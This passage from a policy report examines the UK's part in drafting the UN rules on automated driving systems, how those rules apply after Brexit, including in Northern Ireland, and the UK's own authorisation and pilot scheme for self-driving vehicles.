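| October 2025 | Vehicle lifecycle | Canada, European Commission, Japan |
| October and November 2025 | Administrative provisions; mutual recognition | |
| December 2025 | Fallback from an ADS to driver assistance | Germany |

The March 2025 draft is the best evidence that the UK had a central role in writing the regulations. For its April session, the group prepared tables for discussing each chapter, from the definitions to the safety case, and numbered them as addenda to the British paper. But the group already had a consolidated draft in February, so the UK was at least partly editing a shared text.

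The UK also did much of the work on how approvals would operate under the 1958 Agreement. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to authorities receiving an approval from abroad. The British representative explained that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

DfT commissioned research on the data recorder from TRL, a British transport research company. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes the work. TRL first identified which data from an automated vehicle might be useful, and its collision investigators then separated the essential items from the nice-to-have ones. TRL wrote a specification for each priority item, trying to keep the burden on manufacturers low, and checked against international standards that recording it was feasible. It also worked through imaginary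 incidents to show the UN group why investigators would need each item.

A conventional event data recorder typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so it may record nothing when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. TRL wanted the DSSAD to capture such collisions, as well as system failures and handovers to the driver. DfT submitted the results to the UN group working on data recorders.

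### How much influence the papers prove

The clearest case of British influence on the binding text is a one-word change that the UK proposed jointly with the Netherlands, Canada and the European Transport Safety Council in April 2026. The draft of Regulation 185 referred to a user looking at "a driving task relevant area", and they proposed changing "a" to "the". The group accepted the change and put it in its amendments to both texts, which GRVA adopted in May.

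The UK's paper set out to define "minimal risk condition", but the group instead adopted "mitigated risk condition", a term proposed in February 2025 by a paper with no listed author. Part of the British definition may have survived under the new name.

The UK had more visible success with the guidance on the "competent and careful" driver. On 31 May 2026 it proposed that manufacturers should explain how they apply this standard, taking account of national differences. They could compare the system with a reference driver or assess its behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A later version of the text in the same document keeps these points, often in nearly the same words, and adds that manufacturers may combine approaches and that none is presumed better. The similar wording is good evidence of British drafting, but the guidance is not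 binding.

Other subjects are harder to trace to the UK. The UK's papers covered the rules of the road, and the adopted texts require an ADS to follow traffic rules, but Regulation 157 already required this of an ALKS. TRL's published summary of its data recording work describes the method but does not list the items TRL recommended, so readers cannot tell from it which ones reached the final text.

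### The votes and the linked amendments

The committee of the 1998 Agreement established GTR No. 26 on 24 June 2026. The UK voted in favour, along with Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

WP.29 adopted Regulation 185 at the same session. The minutes of the GTR vote record the adoption but give no tally. Since a UN Regulation needs four-fifths of the votes cast, no more than a fifth can have been against.

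The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement on 30 July, so the six-month objection period runs until the end of January 2027. Regulation 185 will then enter into force unless too many parties object. The treaty does not allow this to happen in about a month, as predicted in an early report, Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

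WP.29 also adopted amendments to around ninety existing regulations, many of which were written for vehicles with a human driver and ordinary controls. Expert groups had submitted 92 proposals covering 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UK had helped screen the existing regulations since at least November 2022, when it reviewed the rules on motorcycle brakes and lane departure warnings. In October 2025 it also proposed changes to Regulation 157.

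A new regulation on lamps that show when an ADS is driving is still in draft, and the Commission and the Netherlands have reservations about the proposed turquoise colour, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Criticisms and replies

When the US government consulted on the draft GTR, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) supported the general idea of comparing an ADS with a competent and careful driver, but argued that the comparison was insufficient without objective criteria. Regulation 157 at least has a formula for when a car must avoid a vehicle cutting in. The British guidance would make manufacturers explain their method, which helps an assessor follow the argument. But two manufacturers could still choose different benchmarks, two authorities could accept them, and Britain would have to recognise both approvals.

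The benchmark may also seem modest. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68 per cent of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars. A competent and careful driver is better than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But an ADS does not get tired and can watch every direction at once, so it could reasonably be expected to do better than a careful human. The regulations allow an ADS to exceed the benchmark but do not require it to.

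Consumer Reports also warned that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" without independent review. This risk is greater in countries with self-certification than under Regulation 185. The trade bodies OICA and CLEPA did not respond directly to either point, but told WP.29 that the safety case approach ensures a high level of safety while leaving room for innovation.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the regulations but called them only the beginning of an evolving framework. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director said the true test would be experience on the road. He was also concerned that drivers confuse systems that assist them with systems that drive for them, and that responsibility could shift to the user while the automated system was driving.

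Germany and the UK have proposed letting an ADS fall back to assisted driving, which is directly relevant to this confusion. A driver who had been free to look away would have to start supervising the car, which might still be steering itself. The drafting group has listed such transitions among the provisions to improve. It also listed remote assistance among the subjects the first versions do not address, although driverless fleets may depend on it when a vehicle gets stuck.

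WP.29 has extended the group's mandate by three years. The group plans at least two rounds of amendments to both regulations, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. By then the authorities should have some in-service reports to work from, if manufacturers have put approved vehicles on the road.

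## How UN rules take effect in the UK after Brexit

Regulation 185 will bind the UK from early 2027 unless the government opts out or more than a fifth of the parties object. The UK will then have to accept driving systems that other countries have approved under the regulation. A car with such a system will still need approval as a whole vehicle, for which Great Britain and Northern Ireland have different rules, and then permission under British law to drive itself.

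### A separate vote under the same treaties

The UK joined the 1958 Agreement in its own right in 1963, ten years before it joined the European Communities, so leaving the EU did not affect its membership. Other parties still accept VCA's approvals under UN Regulations, and the UK still accepts theirs.

Brexit changed how the UK votes at WP.29. The EU fixes a single position for all its members before a session. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/433* (2025), adopted a week before the March 2025 session, committed the EU to vote for a long list of proposals, including amendments to 22 existing Regulations. When the UK was a member, British ministers helped set these positions, and the Commission cast the UK's vote along with the others. The UK now decides its own vote but has no say in how the EU casts its 27 votes.

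The UK has so far had little need to use its freedom to disagree with the EU on automated driving. It proposed the 2023 task force jointly with the Commission, and both voted for GTR No. 26. British officials already co-chaired WP.29 groups when the UK was in the EU, so its part in the drafting is not a result of Brexit.

### The Trade and Cooperation Agreement

The Trade and Cooperation Agreement has governed trade between the UK and the EU since 2021. Its annex on vehicles, *Motor vehicles and equipment and parts thereof*, recognises WP.29 as the relevant international standards body. The main commitments are:

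- Neither side should have technical rules that diverge from a UN Regulation or GTR, even one that is nearly finished, unless it can show that the UN rule is ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as road safety.
- A side that introduces a divergent rule must justify it if the other asks, and should review it regularly, preferably at least every five years.
- Each side must accept valid UN approvals without further testing or marking, much as under the 1958 Agreement.
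- Neither side may refuse a vehicle that the other has approved just because it contains a technology that the importing side has not yet regulated. It needs reasonable grounds for believing that the technology creates a risk.

Both sides must "systematically consider" applying new UN Regulations, but they can decide against it. Either can also take dangerous vehicles off its market.

The annex does not make an EU whole-vehicle approval valid in Britain, or a British one valid in the EU. A manufacturer can use the same UN approvals for its brakes, lamps and driving system in both places, but it has to apply for whole-vehicle approval separately in each.

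British and EU officials discuss the annex in a joint working group. In June 2025 the EU side noted that the UK aimed to align with UNECE requirements for automated vehicles, according to the minutes of the Working Group on Motor Vehicles (2025). Neither side had anything to report about applications involving new technologies. A year later, neither knew of any specific problem with market access, according to the *Minutes of the third meeting of the Working Group on Motor Vehicles* (2026). The annex therefore seems to have caused few problems so far, but nobody appears to have tested it with a driverless car.

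### The Great Britain type-approval scheme

EU Regulation 2018/858 is the framework for approving cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers in the EU. After Brexit the UK kept its own copy as "assimilated" law, which stays in force until ministers or Parliament change it. A 2022 statutory instrument, SI 2022/1273, turned this copy into a separate scheme for Great Britain. The Department for Transport's call for evidence *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, describes how the scheme works.

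New models have needed a GB approval since 1 February 2024. Models already on sale could use a provisional approval, which recognised their EU approval and expired after two years. DfT therefore expected every new vehicle in these categories to have full GB approval by February 2026. Manufacturers can instead get a medium-series approval for cars and vans made in numbers below 1,500 a year, or a small-series approval, which has a limit of 250 or 500, depending on the category. Importers and builders of single vehicles can have each one approved individually.

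Motorcycles, quadricycles and tractors still have only provisional approval schemes, which run until the end of 2027. Regulation 185 covers some light four-wheeled vehicles, so a small delivery vehicle of this kind could have a UN-approved driving system before Britain has a permanent scheme for approving the rest of the vehicle.

UN Regulations supply most of the technical requirements for cars and lorries in the GB scheme. But the UK can apply a Regulation under the treaty for years before making it compulsory at home. It has applied Regulation 157 since January 2021, and DfT announced only in June 2025 that it would make compliance mandatory in GB type approval, as IoTA's *Incorporating international rules into GB type approval for road vehicles* (2025) reported.

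The government does not appear to have announced a decision on Regulation 185 between the vote in June 2026 and early December. Three months before the vote, the Department for Transport (DfT) was still warning companies that its position could change. But a refusal would be surprising. DfT said in its call for evidence that it expected the British approval requirements for automated vehicles to be "closely linked" to the UN's work. By voting for GTR No. 26, the UK also took on a duty to start its national process for adopting technical requirements that are meant to match those in Regulation 185. If ministers do nothing, Regulation 185 will bind the UK by default, but making it compulsory in Great Britain would take a separate decision.

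### Northern Ireland and the presumption of alignment

Vehicles for Northern Ireland need EU approval. Under the Windsor Framework, the 2023 agreement on Northern Ireland's trading arrangements, many EU rules on goods still apply there so that goods can cross the land border with Ireland without checks. A manufacturer that wants to sell one model throughout the UK must therefore satisfy both the GB and EU schemes.

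If the GB and EU schemes diverged, manufacturers might have to build separate versions for Great Britain and Northern Ireland, or stop selling some models in the smaller market. This is one reason the government has an "explicit presumption in favour of alignment" with the EU in the GB scheme. DfT's other reason is that manufacturers supply a broader European market. The presumption matters most where requirements come only from EU law, because UN Regulations already keep the two schemes close elsewhere.

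In May 2026 British officials told the EU that they expected full alignment with the Euro 7 emissions rules by November. In July the government decided to require 18 safety technologies in mass-produced vehicles, partly to align safety standards, according to the Department for Transport's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026).

Alignment is harder for driverless vehicles because the EU has not finished its own rules. It told the Working Group on Motor Vehicles and Parts that it still planned to adapt its approval framework to automated driving systems. Both sides also noted that individual member states decide some aspects of putting automated vehicles into use. Britain has no single EU rule to follow on those aspects.

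### Why an approved car still needs authorisation

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a second decision, called authorisation. VCA will make both decisions, but they differ in what they cover:

| | Type approval | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| What VCA decides | Whether a model meets the technical requirements on safety, security and the environment | Whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in particular places and circumstances |
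| Main source of the rules | UN Regulations and assimilated EU law | The 2024 Act, its secondary legislation and a Statement of Safety Principles |
| Effect of a foreign UN approval | VCA must accept it for the subjects it covers | It may serve as evidence |
| Who answers for the driving | Not covered | A named company or individual |
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Expected in the second half of 2027 |

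To be authorised, a vehicle must pass the self-driving test in section 1 of the Act. It must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally using that feature. "Autonomously" means that nobody is controlling or monitoring the vehicle, which is much the same as "driving itself" in the 2018 Act. The result can depend on location, so the same car could pass on motorways but fail in a city centre.

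A UN approval cannot cover all of this, and it does not establish who is legally responsible for the driving. Authorisation does, by naming an authorised self-driving entity, which must keep the vehicle safe and legal throughout the vehicle's life. The entity must be competent, of good repute, and have enough money to keep updating the software and pay any penalties. A vehicle that travels without anyone able to take over also needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys. If things go wrong, the government can fine either company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation or licence.

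The Act calls a person who may have to take over driving the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, but must be awake, sober and in the driving seat. This immunity normally ends when the time allowed to respond to a transition demand runs out.

That period is one point on which British and UN rules could diverge. Regulation 157 gives the driver at least ten seconds, but the draft of Regulation 185 set no minimum and let the manufacturer justify its own figure. DfT asked in its call for evidence whether Britain should set one. If Britain chose ten seconds, a car designed for eight could have a valid UN approval and still be refused authorisation. The government would then probably have to defend the British minimum under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement. It could reasonably argue that the minimum protects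 road safety, but it would need evidence that eight seconds was too short.

The standards for authorisation are unfinished. A consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government had not formally responded to the call for evidence when the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

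### The pilot scheme

Companies can apply to run vehicles without a safety driver before the rest of the Act takes effect. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), published on 31 March, explains how. A pilot needs ordinary vehicle approval and registration, plus a vehicle special order exempting it from rules it cannot meet. For example, the department expects most applicants to need an exemption from a 1986 rule on leaving vehicles unattended. The Transport Secretary must also list the vehicle as self-driving under the 2018 Act. A pilot that carries passengers also needs an automated passenger services permit.

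For the special order, DfT took most of its vehicle requirements from UN texts. Regulation 185 was still a draft, so the guidance refers to the version presented to WP.29 in March 2026:

| Requirement for a pilot | UN text that informs the assessment |
|---|---|
| No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | The draft Regulation as a whole, with industry standards |
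| Performs the whole driving task safely and lawfully without human control or monitoring | Section 6.1 |
| Interacts safely with its users | Section 6.2 |
| Records data for monitoring safety | Section 6.3.1 |
| Safety management system | Section 7.1 |
| Suitable virtual testing | Section 7.2 |
| Safety case | Section 7.3 |
| Reports of collisions and other occurrences | Annex 3 |
| Protection from cyber attack | Regulation 155 |
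| Secure software updates | Regulation 156 |
| Resistance to electromagnetic interference | Regulation 10 |

VCA's method is also close to the UN's. VCA audits the company's processes, reviews the safety case and then runs spot checks in simulation, on a track and on real roads. A company preparing for a British pilot therefore does much of the work it would need for a UN approval, and VCA gets practice in judging that kind of evidence. But the UN sections only "inform" the assessment. An applicant can propose another method if it explains why the usual one is unsuitable and how the alternative is equivalent.

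DfT wrote separate requirements for the company operating the vehicles. Remote staff may advise the driving system but not drive the car. The rules on remote staff are particularly useful because the first version of Regulation 185 does not address remote assistance. The operator also needs insurance, a way to detect problems with passengers, and an incident plan that explains how firefighters can get into the vehicle and stop it from moving. It must report relevant occurrences within 24 hours of learning of them and follow up within 30 days.

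DfT warned that vehicles designed only for driverless use, without a driver's seat or manual controls, were "unlikely to be approvable" under the existing routes. A special order cannot solve this, because the vehicle normally needs type approval or individual approval before it can be registered, and those rules are written for vehicles with someone at the controls. WP.29's June 2026 amendments to around ninety older Regulations should remove some of the obstacles, but the GB scheme would have to incorporate them. Section 91 of the 2024 Act lets the Transport Secretary adapt the remaining requirements. In the meantime, the practical choice is a conventional car with an automated driving system added.

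### Progress by late 2026

The permit regulations came into force on 15 May 2026, and applications opened on 22 May, according to Awan (2026) in *Applications open for self-driving taxi and bus operators in the UK*. The government had promised robotaxis in London by that spring. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September, but with a driver in every car. Transport for London (TfL) had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which must have a licensed driver who remains responsible throughout the journey. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process.

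The service began with 12 cars, according to Kersley's *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (2026). Anonymous sources had told the *Financial Times* that TfL caused the delay by refusing to produce the guidelines companies needed. Kersley also blames disputes inside TfL, problems with the technology and a power struggle at City Hall. The cars still had drivers as of 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

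### A driverless taxi in Leeds and Belfast

Suppose a manufacturer adds a driving system to an electric car that still has a steering wheel and pedals, and wants to run the car as a taxi with nobody in the driving seat.

1. The German authority approves the driving system under Regulation 185, once that is in force. If the UK has not opted out, VCA must accept the approval.
2. The manufacturer applies to VCA for GB approval of the whole car. The UN approvals cover most of the requirements, and VCA checks the rest. The car can then be registered.
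3. Before late 2027, the car needs a special order and a place on the list of self-driving vehicles. Under the full Act it would need authorisation to travel in Leeds with no user-in-charge, as well as a company that answers for its driving and a licensed operator.
4. The operator applies for a passenger permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). The agency consults the emergency services and any traffic authorities that the service would substantially affect, according to the government's guidance *Automated passenger service permits local authority and transport body roles*. It cannot issue the permit unless Leeds City Council consents, because the council licenses taxis there. If the service also runs in Bradford, Bradford's council has to consent too.

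The German approval of the driving system is just as useful in Belfast, but the GB approval of the whole car is not. The manufacturer needs an EU whole-vehicle approval there, and the EU has not finished adapting its framework to such systems. With that approval, the manufacturer could sell the car in Belfast, but the taxi would still need a driver, because the pilot scheme, the 2018 list and authorisation under the 2024 Act do not extend to Northern Ireland.

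### How much Britain should check for itself

In July, the technology trade association techUK (2026) called for autonomous passenger vehicles to be approved in London, where several of its members were preparing to deploy them. Every British requirement beyond the UN's adds cost and delay for these companies. The UK is a fairly small market, so a manufacturer might launch elsewhere first. Extra requirements would also undermine the government's attempt to keep Great Britain's rules close to Northern Ireland's.

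The case for national checks depends largely on where the safety evidence comes from. In the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), members were not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex streets. They heard about cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres, and poor interactions with emergency services. The former head of San Francisco's transport agency questioned the operators' safety claims even for American streets. A good safety case should already cover London, but a foreign authority may be poorly placed to judge that part, so VCA has good reason to examine the local evidence itself.

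Many of the committee's other concerns were about the service rather than the car, including wheelchair access, congestion, the loss of drivers' jobs and what happens if someone assaults a passenger. Full alignment with UN rules would not resolve these, because the UN does not regulate taxi services. The committee and the government disagree about which British body should decide. The committee wants TfL to issue permits. CCAV's deputy director, Connick (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, defended national permits as a way to apply the same safety standards everywhere, with local consent to deal with local effects. He told the committee that the government had no plans to change this.

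National checks are hardest to defend when they repeat the UN assessment, as with the listing review for ALKS cars. VCA could avoid most of this by using the approval file as its main evidence for authorisation and asking only for what is missing, such as results from British roads. DfT asked in its call for evidence which type-approval evidence should count towards authorisation, but it has not yet decided.
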